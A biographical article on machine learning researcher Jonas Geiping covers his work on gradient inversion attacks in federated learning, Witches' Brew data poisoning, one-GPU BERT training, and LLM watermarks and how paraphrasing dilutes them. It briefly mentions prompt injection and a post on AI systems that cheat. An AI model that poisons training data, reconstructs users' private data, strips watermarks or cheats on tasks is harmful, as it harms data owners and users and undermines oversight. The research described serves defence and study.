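# Jonas Geiping: from a doctorate in Siegen to a research group in Tübingen

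## Doctorate at the University of Siegen

Jonas Geiping is a German machine learning researcher who works on the safety, security and efficiency of AI systems. He came to the field from applied mathematics. The University of Münster's page *Herr Jonas Alexander Geiping* lists him as an alumnus of its Institute for Analysis and Numerics but gives no degree or dates. He submitted his doctoral thesis at the University of Siegen, in western Germany, in January 2021 and defended it on 9 April. He then held postdoctoral positions at Siegen and the University of Maryland, according to *Jonas Geiping*, a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences. Since October 2023 he has led a research group in Tübingen, at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

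### The thesis

Geiping's supervisor in Siegen, Michael Moeller, had also started out in applied mathematics in Münster. According to the Lamarr Institute's page *Prof. Dr. Michael Möller*, he took his doctorate there, worked for the film camera maker ARRI and in a computer vision group in Munich, and has been a professor in Siegen since 2016. Geiping arrived before Moeller had much of a group. In his acknowledgements he writes that he "started alone", and he thanks Research Training Group 1564, a doctoral programme of the German Research Foundation (DFG) at Siegen, for welcoming him. Two of Geiping's co-authors, Hartmut Bauermeister and Hannah Dröge, later joined Moeller's group. The external examiner was Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, whose group Geiping visited for a few months during the doctorate.

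Geiping's cumulative thesis, *Modern Optimization Techniques in Computer Vision* (2021), reprints five papers, each with a note on who contributed what. Three are on classical imaging. *Composite Optimization by Nonconvex Majorization-Minimization* (2018, with Moeller) addresses problems with many misleading local optima, such as recovering depth from a time-of-flight camera, by repeatedly replacing the hard function with a simpler one that lies above it and that a computer can minimize outright. *Parametric Majorization for Data-Driven Energy Minimization Methods* (2019, with Moeller) presents a less computationally demanding way to tune an image-processing model from examples. *Fast Convex Relaxations using Graph Discretizations* (2020, with Fjedor Gaede, Bauermeister and Moeller) divides an image into regions by computing on patches of similar pixels, which cuts running time and memory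 use by up to a factor of ten.

### Bilevel optimization

Bilevel optimization, in which one part of an optimization problem is itself the solution of another, connects Geiping's imaging work to his security work. He explains it with denoising. An "energy" function scores each candidate clean picture x for a noisy photograph y, and the candidate with the lowest score is chosen. One term of the score measures how closely x resembles y. A second term, the regularizer, measures how much x looks like a natural image. How strongly the regularizer should count can be learned from pairs of noisy and clean pictures, which creates two nested problems. The inner problem is to denoise a picture for a given setting θ, and the outer problem is to find the θ whose denoised pictures come closest to the clean ones.

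A picture consisting of a single number illustrates this. Suppose the measured value is 3, the true value is 2, and the denoiser returns the x that minimizes (x − 3)² + θx². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(x − 3) + 2θx = 0, so x = 3/(1 + θ). The denoiser returns 3 unchanged when θ = 0 and overshoots to 1.5 when θ = 1. The best setting is θ = 0.5, which returns the true value of 2.

The inner problem here has a formula for its solution. For a real image, it has as many unknowns as there are pixels and usually no formula, and each adjustment of θ means solving it again for every training image and working out how each solution would shift. The 2019 paper shows that it can fail to skip the inner problem and just choose θ so that the true picture sits at a flat point of the energy. Suppose the energy is (θx − 3)² and the true value is x = 2, so that the right answer is θ = 1.5. The slope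 at x = 2 is 2θ(2θ − 3), which is zero at θ = 1.5 but also at θ = 0, where the energy equals 9 for every x and the model has learned nothing. This failure is called a collapse. Geiping and Moeller avoid it by minimizing functions that provably lie above the true outer error, so that driving such a function to zero drives the true error to zero too.

The last two papers of the thesis apply the same structure to attacks, with someone else's training as the inner problem. One is about data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to make a model misbehave in a way the attacker chose, and the other is about privacy.

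### *Inverting Gradients*

In federated learning, a server sends a model to many users, such as phones or hospitals. Each user computes a gradient on local data and sends it back, but keeps the data. The gradient is a list of numbers describing how the model's error changes as each of its parameters changes. Many people believed this protected privacy more or less by itself. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues, describing such a system for mobile devices in 2019, attributed the protection to the "ephemeral and focused nature" of the updates. Geiping, Bauermeister, Dröge and Moeller, the first three as equal contributors, tested this belief in *Inverting Gradients* (2020), a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Their attacker is an "honest-but-curious" server, which may store and study each user's update but may not redesign the model or send out manipulated parameters.

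The belief is false for fully connected layers, because a server can calculate such a layer's input from its gradients. Each neuron in the layer multiplies every input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. If the error changes by 0.3 per unit of a neuron's output, the gradient for its bias is 0.3, and the gradient for each weight is 0.3 times the input that the weight multiplies. A server that receives a bias gradient of 0.3 and weight gradients of 0.6 and 1.5 can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to get the inputs, 2 and 5. Geiping and colleagues prove that this works wherever the layer is in the network and whatever surrounds it, provided at least one bias gradient is not zero.

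The division recovers one input at a time. Suppose the user averages over two examples, and the second is (4, 1) with a bias gradient of 0.1. Leaving aside the constant factor from averaging, the server receives 0.4 for the bias and 1.0 and 1.6 for the weights, and division yields (2.5, 4), which matches neither example. Image classifiers also usually begin with convolutions, which slide small filters across the picture, instead of a fully connected layer. The division then recovers only an internal summary of the picture.

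For these networks the paper uses guesswork and correction. The attacker starts from random noise, computes the gradient that this fake image would have produced, compares it with the gradient the user sent, and adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han had done this in 2019 by minimizing the squared distance between the gradients. Geiping and colleagues compare only their directions:

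$$\min_{x\in[0,1]^n}\; 1-\frac{\langle g(x),\,g^*\rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g^*\|}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Here g(x) is the gradient of the guess, g* is the gradient the user sent, and TV (total variation) penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They ignored the gradients' length because it mostly reflects how far training has progressed, whereas the direction carries information about the image. They also replaced the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the pixels.

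The first experiment reconstructs 100 images (32 by 32 pixels, from the CIFAR-10 collection), one at a time. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher means closer to the original.

| Network | State | Squared distance, old optimizer | Direction, new optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small, smooth) | untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| LeNet | trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet20-4 (deeper) | untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
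| ResNet20-4 | trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The older method does far better on the easiest network but performs poorly on the others. The new one still works on those, though 13.95 is not a high score, and the case for a privacy breach rests partly on looking at the pictures. A further test on a trained ResNet-18 measured how much parts of the method contributed. The full attack averaged 20.12 decibels over ten images. Returning to squared distance lowered that to 15.13, and returning to the old optimizer lowered it to 5.13, so the choice of optimizer mattered most. Removing the total variation term barely lowered the score.

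The attack also worked on full-size photographs from ImageNet with a trained network of 152 layers. The team used every thousandth image of the validation set instead of picking good ones, and the results varied a lot. The attack clearly reconstructed two pictures of tench, a fish, but recovered almost nothing from a picture of a black swan. With a smaller network, the lettering on an ambulance stayed hidden.

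In practice, users often train for several steps on several images before they report back. With one image and a very small learning rate (the size of each training step), the reconstruction was almost as good after 100 local steps as after one, at 19.39 against 19.77 decibels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at a rate of 0.0001 the model probably hardly moves. The update is then close to the same gradient added up 100 times, which makes little difference to a method that ignores the gradient's length. With eight images, the average score lay between 14.66 and 16.58 decibels, depending on the batch size and the number of passes. The most striking test averaged the gradients of 100 images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognizable, but the paper shows the five clearest, and the objects in them can still be identified. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee protection for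 any individual user, even if it protects most of them.

The set-up favours the attacker in several ways. The server knows the labels, which earlier work had shown how to recover from the gradient in classification tasks. In the experiments with several local steps, no two images in a batch share a label, and the network is untrained. Geiping and his co-authors note that image classification may be unusually vulnerable. They concluded in 2020 that differential privacy, which adds noise calibrated so that no one person's data can change the result by much, "remains the only way to guarantee security". In his thesis, Geiping writes more cautiously that it "possibly remains" the only way, and that applications need checking case by case.

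### How far the risk holds in practice

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how other researchers extended the attacks to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds of training, and to language models. Studies of whether the attacks would succeed outside the laboratory have mostly found that they would not against ordinary image models.

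An early objection concerned batch normalization, a common kind of layer that rescales a network's internal values by their current mean and variance. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found the published attacks impractical when users update these statistics during training, as they normally would, but then built an attack that works in that setting. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, went further and called the attacks "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They found that even simple processing of the gradient before sending, such as coarse rounding, defeats the attacks. They also proved that reconstruction gets much harder as users take more local steps, and found that it succeeds only early in training. These last two findings seem to conflict with the 2020 paper,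 which reported success with 100 local steps and with trained networks. The paper's tiny learning rate may explain the first conflict. The second is harder to explain, and the leaked images from the 152-layer network remain examples of what can happen.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of the original method in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They strengthened the 2020 objective, which combines gradient direction with total variation, gave the attacker the labels, and limited the batch to one image. Of five modern ImageNet networks, only Swin-T leaked anything recognizable, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. The attack also failed on three object detectors when users trained them in the normal way. Small design choices decided the outcome, as a ResNet-18 leaked when it normalized before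 each convolution but not when it normalized afterwards.

Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image in each setting and left out attackers who already have a generative model of the kind of data the user holds. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolution, similar to the setups they found vulnerable. So the 2020 attack looks like a weak threat to a large, current image model when the server follows the rules, but not to a small hospital model.

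The arithmetic of the fully connected layer has held up better than the guesswork. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses the same division to recover whole batches. The method finds a neuron that responded to only one example, divides to get that example, subtracts its share from the rest of the gradient, and repeats. In the example above, dividing the gradient of a neuron that responds only to the second input gives (4, 1). Subtracting that input's 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 from the mixed gradient leaves 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5, and dividing again gives the first input. A server that only observes recovers 94 to 100 percent of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images this way, exactly and with their labels. The method requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer and a user who sends the gradient of a single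 step. Few image classifiers begin with such a layer, but networks for tables of numbers commonly do, and the method also recovers a complete batch of 64 table rows.

Many hospitals have data in tables of numbers. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the shared model weights might expose patient data to gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. Evidence that modern image models resist gradient inversion is of little use in judging a case like this.

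Geiping and colleagues noted that inverting gradients becomes nearly trivial if a malicious server can redesign the model, for instance by putting a fully connected layer at the front. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack by a malicious server that reconstructs individual examples from large batches without redesigning the model. The danger depends on whether users can detect such attacks. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the model's parameters before local training starts, and argues that with such checks malicious servers are no serious threat to practical systems. Because it appeared nine months before *ARES*, its evidence covers only older attacks.

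Geiping and Moeller returned to the subject with Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) in *Training Data Reconstruction*, which considers an attacker who sees only the finished model's parameters and no gradients. They framed reconstruction as a bilevel problem and tested it on very small networks with at most one hidden layer. Depending on the random starting point, the method produced images that looked like training data but were not in the training set, and an attacker could not tell them from real training images.

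## Work with Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland

Geiping first went to Maryland as a visiting doctoral student. In his thesis, he thanks Tom Goldstein for a "friendly invitation" and the university's Norbert Wiener Center for letting him work in its lab unannounced. The visit lasted a few months, apparently before the pandemic. His 2020 papers with Goldstein's group include one on MetaPoison, a data poisoning attack.

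He later returned as a postdoc, but neither Schmidt Sciences nor his homepage gives the dates. He gave Siegen as his address on a paper first posted in September 2020 and Maryland on one from December 2022, so he had moved by then.

ML Anthology's page *Goldstein, Tom* lists more than thirty papers that Goldstein and Geiping wrote together between 2021 and 2025. Micah Goldblum, whom Geiping met during the visit, co-wrote many of them. John Kirchenbauer and Yuxin Wen worked with Geiping on watermarks. Liam Fowl took a doctorate in mathematics at Maryland under Goldstein and Wojciech Czaja. Fowl lists two papers with Geiping, *Robbing the Fed* (2022) and *Decepticons* (2023). Both study how a server in federated learning can obtain users' private data by sending out a tampered model, a case that *Inverting Gradients* had largely set aside.

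### *Witches' Brew*

The data poisoning paper in Geiping's thesis, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), came from both groups, with Moeller and Goldstein as equal senior authors. It appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021 and illustrates the threat with a system that screens luggage images. An attacker wants the system to classify one bag as safe. The attacker can make small changes to a few training images but can't change the labels, which a human checks. The trained system does well on every ordinary test and misclassifies only that bag.

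This is a bilevel problem, with the victim's training as the inner part:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \ell\big(x^t,\,y^{\mathrm{adv}};\,\theta(\Delta)\big)\quad\text{where } \theta(\Delta) \text{ minimizes}\quad \ell(x_1+\Delta_1,\,y_1;\,\theta)+\dots+\ell(x_N+\Delta_N,\,y_N;\,\theta)$$

The victim trains a model on N images xᵢ with labels yᵢ and gets parameters θ(Δ). The attacker chooses the changes Δᵢ, which are zero for most images and small for the rest, so that the trained model gives the target image xᵗ the false label y^adv. The function ℓ measures the model's error on one image.

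Solving this directly would require differentiating through the victim's entire training run. MetaPoison had approximated it by simulating a few training steps on 24 models. That worked on CIFAR-10 but took about as much computation as 8,900 passes through the training data.

*Witches' Brew* replaces the simulation with gradient matching. If the attacker could add the bag to the training set with the label "safe", ordinary training would teach the model to classify it as safe. A training image affects the model only through its gradient, so other images with a similar gradient would have a similar effect. The attacker therefore adjusts the poisoned images until their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled bag. Geiping had used the same comparison of directions in *Inverting Gradients*.

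Whether training helps the attacker depends on the direction of the training gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the attacker's error is (1, 1), and the gradient of the victim's training error is (2, 1). Training moves the parameters against the training gradient, say by (−0.2, −0.1), which changes the attacker's error by about −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. If the training gradient were (−2, 1), the step would be (0.2, −0.1), and the attacker's error would rise by about 0.1.

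Geiping and his co-authors prove that if the two gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, the attacker's error keeps falling until it levels off. They can't prove that the gradients will stay aligned, because the attacker matches them for one set of parameters and the victim's model passes through many others. In their test on a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the gradients stayed aligned. The poisoned data pushed the model towards the attacker's goal throughout training, whereas clean data pushed it away.

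For the main CIFAR-10 test, they picked ten targets at random, altered 1 percent of the training images, and trained eight new models for each target. With changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, a ResNet-18 gave the target the attacker's label 90 percent of the time. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5 percent of the time, and two older methods, designed for models that are only fine-tuned on the poisoned data, succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. Accounting for the random cropping and flipping that victims routinely apply to training images raised the attack's success rate from 32.5 to 91.25 percent.

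The attack succeeded less often on a benchmark of 100 fixed cases that Goldstein's group had built, which allowed changes only half as large. It worked 45 percent of the time against a ResNet-18 and 8 percent against VGG11, a network with a different design. Preparing the poison on a mixture of networks raised the VGG11 figure to 35 percent. No earlier attack on the benchmark succeeded more than 4 percent of the time against any of the networks.

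The larger advance was in scale. Poisoning ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, would have taken over 500 days with MetaPoison on one graphics processor (GPU), but the new attack took less than four hours. Altering about 600 images, or 0.05 percent of the total, by at most 8 brightness levels misled a ResNet-18 in 80 percent of cases. The team also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose models they couldn't inspect. The false label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in all of them. This test used a single target and larger changes to the images, so it is only modest evidence that the attack works against an unknown system.

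Existing defenses did poorly. Most tried to filter out training images with unusual features, but the poisoned images' features were spread out like those of clean images, and filtering did little better than guessing. Differential privacy, which Geiping had recommended as a defense against gradient inversion, limited the attack. But reducing the attack's success rate below 15 percent lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even on CIFAR-10. Few operators would accept that loss to protect against a misclassification they may never encounter.

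Poisoning attacks have since become stronger. In a 2024 paper described on Geiping's *Research* page, Hossein Souri and colleagues, including Geiping and Fowl, used an image generator to create starting images that are especially easy to turn into poison. These images can strengthen any poisoning method then applied to them, including gradient matching.

### *Cramming*

By late 2022 Geiping was also working on efficiency. Companies were competing to train ever larger language models, and few academics could afford to train one. In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) asked how good a model one researcher could train from scratch on a single GPU in a day. One of their reasons was that security problems such as data poisoning and leaks of training data are hard to study if only a few companies can repeat the training.

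Geiping and Goldstein compared their model with BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in words missing from a text, and developers then adapt it to tasks such as judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Its original training run used up to 680 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Each of the three GPUs they tried can perform between 5 and 13 × 10¹⁸ in a day. They could use any raw text but no existing model, not even to select the text. Preparing the data and adapting the finished model to each task didn't count towards the 24 hours.

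Using a smaller model didn't help. Smaller models got through more text in a day but learned less from each word, and these effects nearly cancelled out, so almost every design Geiping and Goldstein tried finished with about the same error. They therefore kept the model's size roughly constant and looked for ways to make each training step faster, for instance by removing the constants (biases) that many layers add to their output. They also moved the layers that rescale the model's internal values, which made training stable enough for larger steps.

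They scheduled the learning rate to reach zero at the end of the day. They removed dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network to keep it from memorizing its data, because a model that sees each text only once has little chance to memorize it. They also improved the data by discarding texts that needed many tokens (words or word fragments) for their length, such as stray web page code, and putting texts made of common tokens first.

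The scores in the table are from GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The table compares BERT with three ways of training a model for one day on an A6000, the fastest of the three GPUs. One is a 2021 recipe that Izsak and colleagues designed for a server with eight GPUs.

| Model | Contradiction task (MNLI) | Grammar task (CoLA) | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fully trained | 83.2 | 56.5 | 80.9 |
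| BERT's original recipe, one day | 56.3 | 10.3 | 52.2 |
| Izsak and colleagues' recipe, one day | 76.2 | 36.3 | 72.9 |
| *Cramming*, one day | 83.9 | 44.5 | 78.6 |

The crammed model comes within 2.3 points of BERT on average and slightly beats it at spotting contradictions. Most of the shortfall comes from CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Geiping and Goldstein suspected either unsuitable settings for that task or too little training text, but didn't determine which. A model trained on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card from 2018, had almost the same average, 78.3, with well under half the computation.

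Undoing the architecture changes lowered the average score by about two points, undoing the data changes by about one, and undoing the training changes by half a point. The changes depend on each other more than these figures show. When the team restored the whole original training procedure and kept everything else, the average fell to 50.2.

Sixteen times as much computing power helped less than one might expect. It raised the average to 80.6, still just short of BERT, and hardly changed the grammar score. The tests also measured understanding of short texts, and BERT-type models don't write essays or hold conversations, so *Cramming* doesn't show that one GPU can produce a competitive chatbot.

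The one-day budget has been useful for narrower questions. In a 2024 paper listed on Geiping's research page, Sean McLeish and colleagues trained a model on one GPU for one day to add numbers of up to 20 digits. Marking each digit's position within its number gave up to 99 percent accuracy on 100-digit sums. Running the same layers repeatedly improved the results further, although Geiping and Goldstein had found no benefit from it in *Cramming*. Geiping and the Maryland group later used that idea again in a much larger recurrent-depth language model.

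### *A Watermark for Large Language Models*

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a way to make machine-written text recognizable (*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, 2023). Kirchenbauer and Geiping contributed equally.

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. To add the watermark, software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The software then adds a constant δ to the score of each green token before the draw, and repeats this with new lists at every step.

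The nudge has the most effect when several next words are plausible. With δ = 2, each green token's weight is multiplied by e², about 7.4. If a green and a red word would otherwise be equally likely, the model picks the green one 88 percent of the time. But after "Barack", the model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9 percent. Even if "Obama" is red and everything else is green, the nudge only lowers that to 99.3 percent. A stricter version that bans red tokens would make the name impossible to write in that case.

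Detection doesn't require the model. Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can rebuild them from the text and count the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the rule should land on green with a share of about γ. For g green tokens out of T, the test is

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens is 100. If 130 are green, z = (130 − 100)/√50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and his co-authors flag a text when z exceeds 4, which should happen by chance about once in 30,000 human texts. For a text of this length, the threshold is 129 green tokens.

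They tested this on about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens each, written by a model with 1.3 billion parameters. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average text had 159.5 green tokens, and the test caught 98.4 percent of the texts. A weaker nudge of δ = 1 lowered that to 76.7 percent. A stronger nudge catches more texts but can make the writing worse. None of the human texts in these runs triggered a false alarm, though 500 texts are far too few to confirm a rate of one in 30,000. That rate comes from a calculation that treats tokens as independent coin tosses. A human text that keeps repeating a phrase containing a green word could break this assumption, so they recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

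The misses were mostly texts in which the model had little choice of words. In one case it reproduced a sports article almost word for word from memory, and z was −1.13. Code has a similar problem, because much of it can be written in only one sensible way.

The paper won one of six Outstanding Paper Awards at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023, where Geiping and Goldstein also presented *Cramming*. The conference had accepted 1,865 papers, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Strong Showing with 24 Papers and an Outstanding Paper Award*. In ICML's *Outstanding Paper Awards*, the committee calls the method "simple and novel" and points to the difficulty of detecting synthetic text.

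### Paraphrasing

The main objection to the watermark is that people can reword a text. Replacing words removes green tokens and changes the lists for the words that follow. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and their co-authors had tested a limited version of this in the first paper by having a small language model replace random words. Replacing 10 percent of the words barely affected detection, while replacing 30 percent badly damaged both the watermark and the text. They also argued that anyone with an equally good model of their own would have no reason to use the watermarked one. That is true, but it also means that the method can't detect text from models whose operators don't add a watermark.

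In March 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues pressed the objection with Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. They proposed that companies store everything their models write and search that database instead. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, replied that paraphrasing dilutes a watermark without erasing it. People and machines tend to keep names, long words and stock phrases, and these carry some of the green surplus with them. The question is then how much text a detector needs. If the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε), the expected length is

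$$T=\frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

In the example above, 65 percent of the tokens were green, so ε = 0.3, and reaching z = 4 takes about 178 tokens. If a paraphrase cuts the green share to 57.5 percent, ε halves to 0.15 and the required length quadruples to about 711 tokens.

They tested the claim on text paraphrased by Dipper and GPT-3.5. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. It was above 0.999 before paraphrasing, and afterward it stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. These results are less useful for a teacher or a platform that has to avoid false accusations, because a detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still miss many texts at a strict threshold. GPT-3.5 is also weak by the standards of late 2026, and a better paraphraser may leave fewer traces of the watermark.

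Fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked passages to try to remove the watermark, and the best three won gift certificates. The students did better than the machines, but the detector still identified their rewrites after about 800 tokens on average, at a strict false alarm rate of one in 100,000. The watermark can therefore survive human rewriting in long documents, but a reworded social media post or a single paragraph of homework would probably escape detection.

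Krishna and colleagues' database detected machine-paraphrased text at least as well as the watermark. The watermark did better when someone pasted short machine-written passages into a long human document, especially with a new version of the test that searches for the stretch with the highest z. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that a determined attacker can break the watermark, for example by asking the model to write in an altered form that is easy to reverse. They consider it useful for tracking text that nobody has tried hard to disguise, and they advise caution in classrooms because false accusations do serious harm and even correct ones do little for learning.

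Other researchers have continued to build on the green and red lists. *BiMark* (2025), which calls the original scheme "pioneering", chooses the green list by coin flips, a method meant to leave the model's word probabilities unchanged on average. Geiping and Goldstein have also worked on detecting text without a watermark. In 2023 they warned that such text might become impossible to detect as models improved. A year later, with Abhimanyu Hans and other colleagues, they presented Binoculars, a detector that compares how two related language models score a text. According to the abstract on Geiping's research page, it caught over 90 percent of samples from ChatGPT and other models of the time, with one false alarm in 10,000.

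## The research group in Tübingen: appointment, funding and awards

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, in south-west Germany, was less than four months old when Geiping moved there. It was the first institute of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Europe's first ELLIS Institute is launched in Tübingen*. ELLIS is a network of machine learning researchers that had 39 local units in 14 countries by mid-2023.

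Most of the money for the ELLIS Institute Tübingen comes from the Hector Foundation of the donor Hans-Werner Hector. In January 2022 the foundation promised €100 million over ten years, according to the institute's *Hector foundation supports the establishment of an ELLIS institute* (2022). The state of Baden-Württemberg added €25 million. The institute started on 1 July 2023 under Bernhard Schölkopf, who was also president of ELLIS. The state's science minister, Petra Olschowski, formally opened it in June 2024 (science news service idw, 2024), eight months after Geiping started working there.

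Hector's gift comes to €10 million a year, and the institute planned to recruit up to 15 group leaders. Olschowski expected the gift to make the institute competitive with the research departments of major AI companies. It may do so in working conditions, but hardly in computing power, so Geiping's interest in training models cheaply is also practical.

### A principal investigator's post

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen calls its group leaders principal investigators. According to its 2025 call for applications, *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows*, they start with a six-year appointment, "no teaching and minimal service obligations", and money for staff, equipment and running costs. Professors at German universities, by contrast, usually have permanent posts and have to teach. The institute also offers second appointments at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent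 Systems, which has a tenure track, and outstanding senior candidates can also become professors at the University of Tübingen.

An earlier call, Cyber Valley's *Principal Investigators (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*, offered nearly the same terms. Both calls had deadlines after Geiping's arrival, so his contract may differ. If the terms are the same, his first six years run until October 2029.

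Geiping was the last of the first four principal investigators to start, on 15 October 2023, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH* (2023). Celestine Mendler-Dünner, who studies machine learning's effects on society, and Wieland Brendel, who works on machine vision, had started on 1 September. Antonio Orvieto, who works on the optimization of deep networks, had followed on 20 September.

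Geiping holds posts at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute and is also a member of the Tübingen AI Center, which the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute run jointly. The Center has permanent government funding, 25 research groups and more than 300 scientists. Geiping sits on its eight-member steering committee and is the only member with the title of group leader. The others are professors, the Center's directors and a vice-president of the university.

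### SEAL

The group is called Safety- and Efficiency-aligned Learning (SEAL). It studies whether technical methods can make AI models safe and how much researchers can achieve with little computing power.

On safety, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Safety- and Efficiency- aligned Learning* gives the group's question as "Can we ever make these models 'safe', and how do we define this?" Defining safety is as hard as achieving it. Geiping and his co-authors could judge their watermark because they had fixed an acceptable rate of false alarms and could count the texts that the detector missed. Nobody has an equally clear standard for a safe chatbot, which has to cope with requests that its developers never thought of. The group describes its aim as investigating whether technical solutions are feasible, which leaves open the possibility that some are not.

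Three of the group's safety topics come from Geiping's years in Siegen and Maryland: data poisoning, watermarks and privacy in federated learning. The group also studies adversarial attacks on language models, in which someone designs an input to make a model misbehave. Unlike data poisoning, such an attack doesn't require access to the training data.

SEAL's research on efficiency also continues earlier work. The group asks whether researchers can train strong models with little computation, a question Geiping and Goldstein studied in *Cramming*, and whether running the same layers repeatedly can extend what a language model can do. It also asks how changes that make a model more efficient affect its safety. For example, a company that compresses a chatbot to save money needs to know whether the smaller version still refuses the same dangerous requests, which ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't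 show.

The group's page lists five doctoral students: Albert Catalán Tatjer, Shashwat Goel, Xueyan Li, Alexander Panfilov and Guinan Su. It also lists one research engineer, Niccolò Ajroldi; two student assistants, Karuna Chandra and Rashika Kukreja; and an intern, Ting-Wen Ko. It lists no postdocs. The former members are Fay Elhassan, a research engineer, and Johannes Bertram, a student assistant.

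Geiping recruits doctoral students through the ELLIS PhD programme, the Max Planck & ETH Center for Learning Systems, and the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems. The ELLIS Institute became an associated partner of the Center for Learning Systems in December 2025. In *Openings*, Geiping asks for a master's degree, ideally in computer science or mathematics, and for good mathematics and coding skills or the eagerness to learn them. Applicants don't need German or experience in machine learning. He asks them to put a seal emoji in the subject line of their email to show that it is meant for him.

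### Colleagues in Tübingen

Two of Geiping's main collaborators on safety joined the institute about two years after him. Maksym Andriushchenko arrived in September 2025 and leads the AI Safety and Alignment group. He took his doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne in 2024 and has a $1 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*. He studies AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and how to measure their capabilities and risks. In April 2026 the institute published a blog post under his and Geiping's names about AI systems that cheat.

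Sahar Abdelnabi followed in October 2025. Her group, COMPASS (Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems), studies the security of AI agents, how people deal with them, and systems in which several agents cooperate. Abdelnabi says in *The Challenge of Test Awareness in AI Evaluation* that her best-known work is on prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system will read, such as a web page, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. She took her doctorate at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and then worked for Microsoft in Britain.

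Geiping also works with people outside the safety groups. Matthias Bethge, a professor at the University of Tübingen and a director of the Tübingen AI Center, works on computational neuroscience and machine learning. Moritz Hardt leads research on the social foundations of computation at the Max Planck Institute. Both sit on the steering committee with Geiping. The Center does not list Ameya Prabhu, another co-author of Geiping's, as a group leader.

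### The Schmidt Sciences grant

Schmidt Sciences lists Geiping and his institution, the ELLIS Institute, under its AI Safety Science programme, but gives no date, amount or project title. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded the non-profit in 2024. The programme funds technical methods of testing language models, so that the models are less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused.

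The programme began in February 2025 with $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). It also offered computing support from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. The announcement names Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Arvind Narayanan among the first recipients but not Geiping. Schmidt Sciences planned further rounds, so he may have joined later, and the average is a poor guide to the size of his grant.

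### The German Pattern Recognition Award

In September 2025 Geiping received the German Pattern Recognition Award at the GCPR, a German computer vision conference, in Freiburg. The German Association for Pattern Recognition (DAGM) has given the prize since 2011 to researchers aged 35 or under with internationally visible work in pattern recognition, computer vision or machine learning. It continues the older Olympus Award and comes with €5,000. Jan Eric Lenssen, who works on 3D representation and neural networks for graphs, also won that year.

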